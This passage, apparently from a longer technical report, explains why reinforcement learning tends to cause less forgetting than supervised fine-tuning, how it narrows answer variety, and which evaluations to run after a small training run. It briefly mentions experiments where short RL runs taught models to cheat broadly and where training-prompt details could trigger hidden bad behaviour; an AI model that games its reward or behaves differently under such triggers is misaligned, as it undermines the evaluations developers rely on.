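Shenfeld and colleagues could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task. They averaged this divergence over the original model's answers, whereas the usual penalty averages over the answers of the model being trained. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, the size of the weight changes explained at most 58%.

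An invented example shows why RL may stay closer to the original model than supervised training does. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The smallest change that makes it always right removes the wrong answer and keeps A and B in proportion, at 86% and 14%. The KL divergence from the original model is then ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. If every demonstration gives answer B, supervised training pushes the model toward giving only B, which is also always right but has a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. Under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training provably ends at the always-correct policy closest to where it started.

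If this explanation is right, supervised training on suitable answers should cause just as little forgetting. In the image experiment, the researchers calculated which correct labels would move the network least, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. In the chemistry task, training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO. An offline method that used both good and bad answers from other sources caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training. These results are evidence against Lai and colleagues' rival explanation that RL's advantage comes from learning from wrong answers. For a developer with a few demonstrations, having the model write its own answers and training it on the correct ones is an inexpensive alternative.

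But RL doesn't always protect other abilities. Training on a single geometry problem made Qwen2.5-7B worse at mathematics, and some of Oh and colleagues' harmlessness runs sharply lowered a small model's scores on general benchmarks. Shenfeld and colleagues tested only fairly small models and don't know why a larger KL divergence on one task should harm others. Their benchmarks mostly measured ability rather than conduct, which the cheating experiments show a short RL run can change broadly. Small amounts of further training can also weaken a model's safety behaviour.

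### Less varied answers

RL can preserve unrelated abilities and still make a model's answers to the trained task more alike. In the example above, the policy would ideally keep A and B in proportion, but ordinary policy-gradient steps favour A. Suppose training adjusts one score for each answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The average reward is 0.7, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.3. The average push on each score is the answer's advantage multiplied by its probability, which is 0.18 for A and 0.03 for B. A's score rises six times as fast as B's because the policy samples A more often, and B's share keeps shrinking.

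Experiments described earlier show this loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues' RL-trained model opened its answers in far fewer ways than its base model. Wu and colleagues' RL-trained model solved fewer problems than a model trained by imitation when both had many attempts. So RL can preserve other skills better than supervised training does, while losing more alternative solutions.

A KL penalty counteracts the loss of variety, because if A and B earn the same reward, the best policy under the penalty keeps their original six-to-one ratio. Without the penalty, an entropy bonus can help. Variety matters to users who want several different suggestions, and to training, since GRPO needs answers that earn different rewards.

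If a learned reward scores one format even slightly higher than others, training can make that format dominant, as happened with lists when Eisenstein and colleagues trained for helpfulness.

### What to check after a small training run

The first check uses prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, set aside before training. A developer who also uses these prompts to choose the best version of the model needs another set for the final score. Otherwise, the score partly reflects luck, as it did in the experiments on one training problem.

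The same property needs testing in other formats. For a model trained to be polite in short chats, these could include long conversations, other languages and tasks with tools. Some tests should leave out any special training instructions, since the behaviour may depend on them. Others should include details from the training prompts, in case these trigger bad behaviour that standard tests miss. It is also worth keeping at least one difficult test that never influences the training data, because a test becomes much less useful as a warning once developers train on similar cases.

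Finally, the developer should compare the original and trained models on properties that the reward did not target, such as general ability, factual accuracy, refusals, answer length, variety, safety and cheating. People should also read some of the answers, since GPT-2's copying and the effects of the reversed reward were both obvious from the text.

These checks can need more prompts than the training did. An 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant rise in refusals from 1.5% to 2.7%, as in OpenAI's experiment, requires about 2,200 separate conversations with each model. Rare failures are even harder to rule out. If a model behaves well in 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.
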